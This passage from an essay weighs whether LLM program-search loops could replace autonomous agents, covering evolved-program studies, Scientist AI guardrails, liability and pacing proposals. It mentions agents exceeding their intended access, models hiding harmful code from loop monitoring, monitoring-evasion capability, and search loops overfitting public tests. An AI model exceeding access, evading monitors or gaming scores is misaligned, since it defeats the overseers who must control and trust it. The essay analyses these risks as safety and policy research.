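| Refactor | Reorganizes the code without changing what it does |
| External dependency | Adds or removes an outside software library |

One of the researchers labelled 200 changes without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets of labels matched exactly for about three quarters of the changes. Agreement was good for every label except external dependency.

Tuning was the most common change, but other kinds of change were more likely to raise the score. Architectural changes had an odds ratio of 1.55, so if 20% of other changes raised the score, about 28% of architectural ones would. External dependencies had the highest ratio, 3.58, but there were only 104 of them, and the model labeled them least reliably.

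Even these changes may not contain a new idea. In one run, the score rose sharply when the model added two existing libraries for numerical optimization. Someone who reads that change learns that a standard tool suits the problem, which is useful but not a discovery. An architectural change may also be new to the program but already described in published work.

Pelleriti and colleagues did not divide the total gain among new ideas, tuning and recombination, which would have been hard because two thirds of the changes had more than one label. Tuning was 1.27 times as common among the changes that led to the final best programs as among all changes. Composition, the label closest to recombination, was 1.21 times as common.

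They did test separately how much tuning alone could achieve on the mathematical tasks. They took a program from partway through a run, kept its structure, and let a standard optimizer adjust its numbers using 24 evaluations. The tuning gap is

$$\Delta = f_{\text{search}} - f_{\text{tuned}}$$

where $f_{\text{search}}$ is the best score of the whole run and $f_{\text{tuned}}$ is the score of the tuned program. A large positive gap would suggest that the rest of the search found a better structure. But tuning matched or beat the run's final score for 13 of 15 programs. In one run on a Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that no three form a very small triangle, the search reached 0.521. Tuning one of its earlier programs reached 0.886, for a gap of −0.365.

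The later rounds of these searches therefore achieved little that tuning couldn't. The earlier rounds may still have contributed ideas by supplying the structure that the optimizer tuned. The runs were also short, whereas AlphaEvolve often uses thousands of candidates.

The records make it fairly easy to trace where a winning program came from. The median chain from the initial program to the best one had only six steps on the mathematical tasks and four in the contests. Reading those changes takes much less time than reading 100 candidates.

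People can learn why a program is better only if the improvement is real. Two of the four loops overfitted the public tests on at least 30% of the contests checked. In one contest, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both improved on the public tests. On the private tests, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points, but ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, so its program had no real improvement for people to learn from.

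### Fitting the data and finding the right equation

Equation discovery is a more direct test of whether a search finds knowledge, because the result is a formula that people can read and compare with the true one. Peng and colleagues tested AgenticEvolve, their agent that runs experiments between submissions, on twelve benchmark problems from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. They compared it with four other methods: the same agent without experiments; SR-Scientist, another agent that can analyse data; LLM-SR, a search loop; and PySR, which evolves formulas without a language model. All except PySR ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

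| Method | Accurate outside the training range | True structure recovered | Recovered exactly | Total model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticEvolve | 12 | 11 | 6 | $6.54 |
| AgenticEvolve without experiments | 8 | 6 | 5 | $12.12 |
| SR-Scientist | 8 | 6 | 4 | $6.59 |
| LLM-SR | 3 | 3 | 0 | $111.34 |
| PySR | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |

The third column also counts equations with extra terms too small to matter. Experiments helped by this measure too, and the full agent cost about half as much as the version without experiments. Being able to analyse data was not enough, since SR-Scientist could do so and recovered only six equations.

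An equation can fit the data well and still be wrong about what causes what. In the three materials problems, temperature $T$ and the other input $\varepsilon$ always changed together, with $T = 273 + 500\varepsilon$. Suppose the true law were $y = 2T$. The equation $y = 546 + 1000\varepsilon$ would fit every data point equally well, but it would wrongly predict that raising the temperature while keeping $\varepsilon$ fixed has no effect on $y$.

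No method could have used this data to separate the two inputs, so Peng and colleagues required only an equation that was correct along that line. The agent's eleven successes are therefore nine full laws and two of these reduced ones. On the third materials problem, three methods made accurate predictions with the wrong structure.

The opposite can happen as well, when the right structure gets a terrible score. One problem describes the growth rate of a population $P$ with a regular cycle:

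$$P\,(a + bP + c\sin\omega t)$$

Whenever a method submitted this formula and left the evaluator to fit the frequency $\omega$, the evaluator fitted a wrong value. The error was between 0.93 and 0.97, on a scale where 1 is no better than always predicting the average. A fixed rule based only on scores would therefore treat the correct equation as a failure.

The agent avoided this by testing many frequencies on the data and fitting the other constants for each one. Two of its three parallel searches submitted the exact equation on their first attempt. When it could not run experiments, the agent had to use official submissions to test frequencies. It started at its 54th submission and succeeded at its 107th.

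The highest-ranked equation isn't always the most informative. On five problems, the agent had found the exact equation, but the selection rule picked a version with negligible extra terms.

Peng and colleagues ran each method only once per problem, so the exact counts could change if the runs were repeated. They also knew the true equations. Without that knowledge, scientists working on an open problem would need new experiments that vary each input separately to find out whether an accurate equation is also the right one.

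### Results that people could and couldn't explain

*Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest case of people learning from a program that search found. It is about permutations, the possible orderings of $n$ objects. The Bruhat order ranks some permutations above others, roughly by how far out of order they are. Sometimes the permutations between two given ones are related to each other like the corners of a $d$-dimensional cube. The mathematicians wanted to know how large $d$ can be, and used AlphaEvolve to search for pairs of permutations that make it large.

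The pattern it led them to is simple when $n$ is a power of two. Number the objects from 0, write each number in binary, and reverse the digits. With eight objects, 1 is 001 and becomes 100, which is 4, while 3 is 011 and becomes 110, which is 6. This gives the ordering

$$0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7$$

The other permutation of the pair is the same list backwards. The permutations between them form a cube in 12 dimensions, while an earlier general result guaranteed only 10. The difference grows with $n$. For 1,024 objects, the new construction gives 5,120 dimensions and the earlier result gives 1,534. No construction can give more than 10,240.

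AlphaEvolve had tested only small cases, but within a few days Ellenberg and colleagues understood why the program worked and could prove that the pattern continues. The permutations inside the cube have a property that mathematicians already knew from numerical integration and finance. The construction also gave a new bound in another branch of algebra. People can reuse the idea without running AlphaEvolve again.

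FunSearch's record cap set of 512 points is still unexplained. Ellenberg, who also worked on FunSearch, writes with his colleagues that they have no satisfying account of why the set is so large, and that there may not be one. (FunSearch did teach its researchers something in the related search where they noticed a symmetry.)

Georgiev and colleagues report a result that is even harder to learn from. The problem is to find a function that, when combined with itself in a certain way, gets as close as possible to a flat block. AlphaEvolve raised the best known score from about 0.902 to 0.961, where 1 is perfect, with a function made of 50,000 steps, so irregular that it is hard even to plot. Nobody has extracted an idea from the steps, although anyone can check the score.

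The difference depends partly on what people ask the program to do. Georgiev and colleagues usually ran AlphaEvolve in a search mode, where each candidate program searches for the best object of one size. The evolved programs are hard to interpret, and people can study only the object they find. In what they call generalizer mode, a candidate has to work for many sizes, which favours a rule over a list of numbers that happen to work. Showing the model only its best solutions for small sizes also helped.

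The researchers tried both modes of AlphaEvolve on the problem of arranging thin triangles that point in different directions so that they overlap and cover as little area as possible. In search mode, AlphaEvolve beat a construction by the mathematician Uri Keich within 5 to 10 steps, but its arrangements were irregular. In the other mode, the researchers asked for short, readable algorithms that work for any number of triangles. The results were worse than Keich's for large numbers of triangles, but improved after the researchers suggested his construction as a starting point. A customer who wants the best score may therefore have to give up some readability, and the idea in a readable program may have come from a person.

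Experts also have to do some of the work of getting a reusable idea from a program. For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve's first construction used complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse. The researchers replaced them with simpler ones, added a random element, and got a better result than either AlphaEvolve's or the best one previously known.

### Explanations, logs and how far to trust them

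A search loop's archive is hard to learn from. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that an AlphaEvolve run can produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. The mathematicians in that study mostly looked at score charts, the objects the programs built, and pictures of those objects. The AI-written summaries were vague but helped them decide which programs to read. One mathematician could not tell whether a result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy".

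Readers can answer that kind of question from an agent's experiment log. In the bin-packing run described earlier, the submitted program stores the agent's estimates of wasted space as a table of 13 points. Someone who found only the program in an archive might not realize what the table represents. The log shows where the table came from and why large gaps are worth keeping. A warehouse manager could repeat the measurement with real items.

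Logs can be long too. The agent made 4,939 requests to the model on the twelve equation problems, or about 410 per problem. People may need an AI to summarize the log, which they would then have to trust.

An agent's account of its own reasoning is less trustworthy than its measurements. In the DNA search described earlier, Smith's agent kept a record of hypotheses and predictions that looked like careful science. But when Smith removed these steps one at a time, each turned out to make little difference to the score and was "essentially theater" in that respect. The hypotheses influenced which programs the agent tried, but they don't explain why the search succeeded. People can still read the final program and test an explanation of it by removing the part that supposedly matters and running the program again.

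A proof is the most trustworthy kind of explanation, and it doesn't have to come from an agent. Georgiev and colleagues used Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, to work out the size of some of AlphaEvolve's constructions. In one case, its proof revealed a link to elliptic curves that explained a strange term in the formula. The researchers checked that proof by hand because it was too difficult for their automatic prover.

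Even a correct proof may teach people little. Tao (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that AI-written proofs often explain trivial steps at length but cover the new ones too briefly or obscure them. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. They can also describe their false starts, whereas Tao finds current AI tools quite opaque about how they reached an answer. An experiment log provides some of this missing history because it records failed tests.

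Tao expects AI to produce proofs faster than mathematicians can absorb them and work them into the standard theory. A study-only strategy would have the same problem with programs, since search can speed up without people learning any faster.

None of these studies measured what people learned. A direct test could give one group of engineers only the winning program, a second group the program and its log, and a third group the program and an AI's explanation. All of them would then try to solve a related problem without AI. Some explanations should be wrong, to measure how often the engineers notice.

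## Whether useful search tools would reduce the pressure to deploy agents

Search loops have produced valuable programs, and people have learned from some of them, but that doesn't mean companies will deploy fewer agents. A delivery company that saves money with a better routing program may spend the savings on agents that answer its customers' emails.

Search loops can be both substitutes for autonomous agents and complements to them. Economists call two products substitutes if a fall in the price of one reduces demand for the other, and complements if it increases that demand.

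FM Logistic's routing program is a likely substitute for an agent. Novikov and colleagues report that it saves the company over 15,000 kilometres of travel a year, so FM Logistic has little reason to pay for an agent to plan the same routes. The saving is modest, though, at about $22,500 a year assuming a cost of $1.50 per kilometre.

In chip design, search tools complement agents. Google regularly uses AlphaEvolve to optimize its next generation of TPUs, the chips it uses to train and run its models. Better chips and the faster Gemini training described earlier both make agents cheaper, which attracts more customers.

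A simple model shows how the two effects combine. Suppose search loops take over a fraction $f$ of the work that agents would have done, and cut the price of the remaining agent work by a fraction $d$. If a 1% fall in price raises use by about $\epsilon$ percent, the use of agents is multiplied by

$$\frac{1-f}{(1-d)^{\epsilon}}$$

If the price elasticity of demand for agents, $\epsilon$, is 1, use of agents falls only if the share of their work that loops replace, $f$, is larger than the fractional drop in their price, $d$. For example, if loops replace 5% of agents' work and make agents 10% cheaper, use rises by 5.6%. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the same changes leave use almost unchanged.

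Nobody has measured these quantities, and both effects may be small compared with the general trend. If the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a 10% cut is equal to only about two weeks of that decline.

### Customers who need only a program

The case for replacing agents with search tools is strongest when the customer only wants a better algorithm. Engineers can test the finished program, install it and leave it running, without giving an agent access to live systems or monitoring what it does there. They might still use an agent to design the program, since agents often find better programs than search tools do at the same cost, but that agent can stay in a closed workspace.

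The five commercial customers that Novikov and colleagues list in their May 2026 post all seem to fit this description, since each wanted something faster or more accurate. Klarna, Schrödinger and the advertising company WPP improved AI models, Substrate sped up simulations used in making chips, and FM Logistic shortened its routes.

But the post doesn't mention whether any of them had considered using an agent or used fewer agents afterwards. There seems to be no published evidence that access to a search loop has changed a decision to deploy agents. A cloud provider could test this by offering free searches to a random half of its interested customers and comparing how much the two halves later spend on agents.

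### Olah's lead argument

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes Olah's hope that people might choose microscopes over agents, even though he did not expect microscopes to win customers in open competition. He thought agents were the default path largely because many people who think about advanced AI see them as the shortest route to it. Much better interpretability tools, or a change in what machine learning researchers value, might open another path.

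Even without that change, he thought microscopes might be enough for quite some time if the interpretability tools were really good and the largest AI coalition had a strong lead over the next largest. The coalition could then use the time to work out how to align agents, or to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Search loops relax the first condition, because people can read a program without looking inside the model that wrote it. They don't relax the second, because a coalition that gives up agents still falls behind once its rivals' agents produce more than its tools do.

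Search loops may also make the change in research values less likely. Olah wanted researchers to design models deliberately, from an understanding of how they work, instead of trying techniques until one scores well. He thought the main question was whether deliberate design could beat automated methods. Search loops automate trial and error, and Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve has improved building blocks for neural networks, among other things. As such searches work better, developers have less reason to design models the way Olah wanted.

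### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious alternative to agents, called Scientist AI. One part of the system generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Each answer comes with a probability that reflects uncertainty about which explanation is correct.

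A search loop usually runs on a model that reinforcement learning has taught to pursue goals. Bengio and colleagues would instead train Scientist AI to estimate how probable an answer is, using an objective that doesn't depend on the system's effects in the real world. To keep it from influencing the events it predicts, people could ask it about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist. It could also propose experiments, so it would suit laboratory science better than a search loop that needs a quick score. But Scientist AI is still a research plan, and nobody has shown that such a system can match the best current models.

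Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to help human scientists, which would make it a substitute for some agents. They also want it to complement agents by acting as a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm from an agent's proposed action and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

The second effect could be strong. In the earlier example, an agent saves a company $1,500 per project after monitoring, but a 1 in 500 chance of a $1 million outage turns that saving into an average loss of $500. If a guardrail blocked nine out of ten outages, the expected damage would fall from $2,000 to $200. The company would then gain an average of $1,300 per project, less the cost of the guardrail, and would deploy the agent.

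Somebody could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to achieve a goal, carrying out its answer and reporting what happened. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and call for technical, security and legal measures to prevent it.

A more promising argument is that countries may find it easier to agree on rules against the most dangerous systems if people can get many of AI's benefits safely. This could work even if no customer voluntarily gives up agents. Suppose agents would be worth $100 billion a year to a country and safer tools $20 billion. A ban on agents would then cost the country $80 billion a year. If the tools improve until they are worth $40 billion, the ban would cost $60 billion. But if the same improvement raises the value of agents to $130 billion, the ban would cost $90 billion, and agreement would become harder.

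### What people use agents for

Much of the demand for agents is for work that search loops can't do. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases. A search loop needs an evaluator that can score thousands of candidates, and no evaluator can do that for an email to a landlord. Nor does recommending a train ticket help a customer who wants one bought. A general model that isn't allowed to act could write the email, but the customer would still have to send it.

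Consumers have adopted such agents quickly. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Some of them may have tried it only once.

Workplace figures are harder to interpret. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees told Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 2026). These figures include the use of chatbots that only answer questions, so the share who knowingly use agents must be smaller.

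The companies that sell search loops have little reason to steer customers away from agents. Google sells AlphaEvolve through the same cloud business that sells access to its Gemini models, which customers can run as agents. Agents usually use more tokens, so a customer who chose a loop instead might well pay Google less. A company that sold only search loops would have a stronger incentive to promote them, but it would probably have to rent its base model from a company that also sells agents.

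Gwern's economic argument, that customers want results more than advice, therefore describes these markets well. Search loops can reduce the number of agents used to design algorithms, but they don't address most other reasons for deploying agents.

### Incidents, pauses and liability

Agents could lose some of their appeal if they became more expensive or less reliable. In 2026 several developers disclosed that their agents had exceeded their intended access. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Its *People must remain in control of the future* describes the competitive cost as real. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of such incidents.

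A pause in training gives search loops little advantage over agents, though. It delays the next base model, which loops need as much as agents do, and customers can keep using the agents they already have. An incident would favour loops only if it led customers or regulators to restrict what agents may do.

Anthropic's delay had a similar effect. It moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text, from November to January. The company also reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic said that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

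Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company released new models during the same autumn, and that its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay. A developer loses more by holding back a finished model. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model between February and June, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

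Liability affects agents more directly, because it puts a price on the harm they do. In the same example, let $q$ be the chance of a $1 million outage and $\lambda$ the share of the damage that the company has to pay for. It will use the agent if

$$\lambda\,q \times 1{,}000{,}000 < 1{,}500$$

The company will accept an outage in one project out of 67 if it pays for a tenth of the damage, but only one in 667 if it pays for all of it. In this model, liability can offset a performance gap as large as the expected payment, which is $1,000 per project with full liability and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an outage.

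The actual size depends on the legal rule and the accident rate, which nobody knows. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law, under which AI companies would pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. His essay, quoted at length in the blogger thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that compliance with AI regulation should not protect a company from such claims. Under a reasonable-care rule, a careful company would owe nothing for many accidents, so the rule would mainly add the cost of being careful, which might be far less than the damage. thezvi agrees with Amodei that liability is necessary but can't ensure safety alone.

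Someone who uses a search loop also faces liability if the program it finds fails. But engineers can test the program before they install it, which makes it easier to show that they took reasonable care.

### Limits on how capable models may become

Agreements could make weaker tools acceptable to companies by preventing their rivals from using stronger ones. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's abilities improve, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed each one. Because the limits would apply to every company, a cautious one wouldn't fall behind its rivals by following them.

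OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position $i$, then over $N$ tokens

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}, \qquad L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

where $L$ is called the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower values.

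In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested limits based on loss and other measurements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Companies could also change their training so that the loss looks worse without making the model weaker. And a limit on pretraining would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour.

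凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange, gives the numbers behind the first objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

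Developers use reinforcement learning to turn models into agents. A limit on loss alone would hold back the base models that search loops and agents share, but companies could still train better agents on top of them. The limit could therefore widen the gap between agents and search loops, which a study-only strategy has to close.

Other measures would suit search loops better. Kaplan wants companies to track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. OpenAI also wants the first limit to depend on whether people can monitor what models do. The fixed software around a loop can record every prompt, reply and score. The model can act only through those replies, although it could still hide something harmful in a program it writes. A rule based on monitoring might therefore let a company run a stronger model in a loop than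 it could deploy as an agent. OpenAI's two principles don't distinguish between loops and agents.

Nobody can yet estimate how large a gap OpenAI's proposed limits would offset. As Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes, the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit lies, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

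Amodei would rely on law instead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published the same day as OpenAI's proposal, sets out five principles for legislation. According to Mynavi News, authorities could block the training or use of a model that poses unacceptable risks. Companies would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this waiting period.

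The waiting period could also restrict some search loops. A company that runs a new model in a loop to speed up the training of its successor is doing the kind of work the rule is meant to delay. The rule would still allow loops for routing or chemistry, and agents for ordinary customers.

Slower development might put more agents into use. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide their computing power, so that outsiders can verify a slowdown. In its example, research on new capabilities falls from 66% of computing power to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. Customers could use that capacity for search loops, but given what they buy now, much of it would probably go to agents.

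### How much performance a delay is worth

Nobody seems to have estimated how much worse a study-only tool could be than an agent and still hold its own under any of these measures. METR's time horizons allow a rough conversion. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a lead or delay of $t$ months corresponds to a factor of

$$2^{t/3.6}$$

in the length of task that an agent can complete.

| Lead or delay | Length | Factor in time horizon |
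|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 1.07 |
| Anthropic's trial waiting period | 14 days | 1.09 |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | 6 weeks | 1.3 |
| Amodei's proposed waiting period | 60–90 days | 1.5–1.8 |
| US lead over China, by release dates | 7 months | 3.8 |
| US lead over China, with unreleased models | 9 months | 5.7 |

The delays in the table are upper limits, since work that continues during a pause makes up some of the lost time. The last two rows come from ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which starts with Epoch AI's figure of seven months and adds two because American companies often wait a while before releasing their best models.

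A coalition with a seven-month lead could rely on a tool as useful as the best agents of seven months ago without falling behind its rivals. If today's best agents have a time horizon of 27 hours, those older agents had a horizon of about seven hours. A search loop may beat such an agent at improving an algorithm that can be scored, but it can't do most of the agent's other work. The lead would also shrink every month unless the coalition's tools improved as fast as its rivals' agents.

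A coalition that sold searches instead of agents might keep its lead for longer. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers gain a lot by learning from American models and would otherwise be 13 to 14 months behind. Much of what they learn comes from agents, because customers can see which tools an agent calls and in what order, even when its reasoning is hidden. A search service could return only the finished program. Rivals could still train on that code, but they wouldn't see the steps that produced it.

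Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how far ahead the country would need to be to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that fear of losing to China shapes the debate more than measured capabilities do. If she is right, a better search tool wouldn't reassure anyone.

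The lead may also be far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. At the rate METR currently reports, holding agents back for three years would mean giving up a thousandfold increase in their time horizon. That rate may not last, but no search tool could make up for a gap that large in an open market, so the agreement would have to bind every serious competitor.
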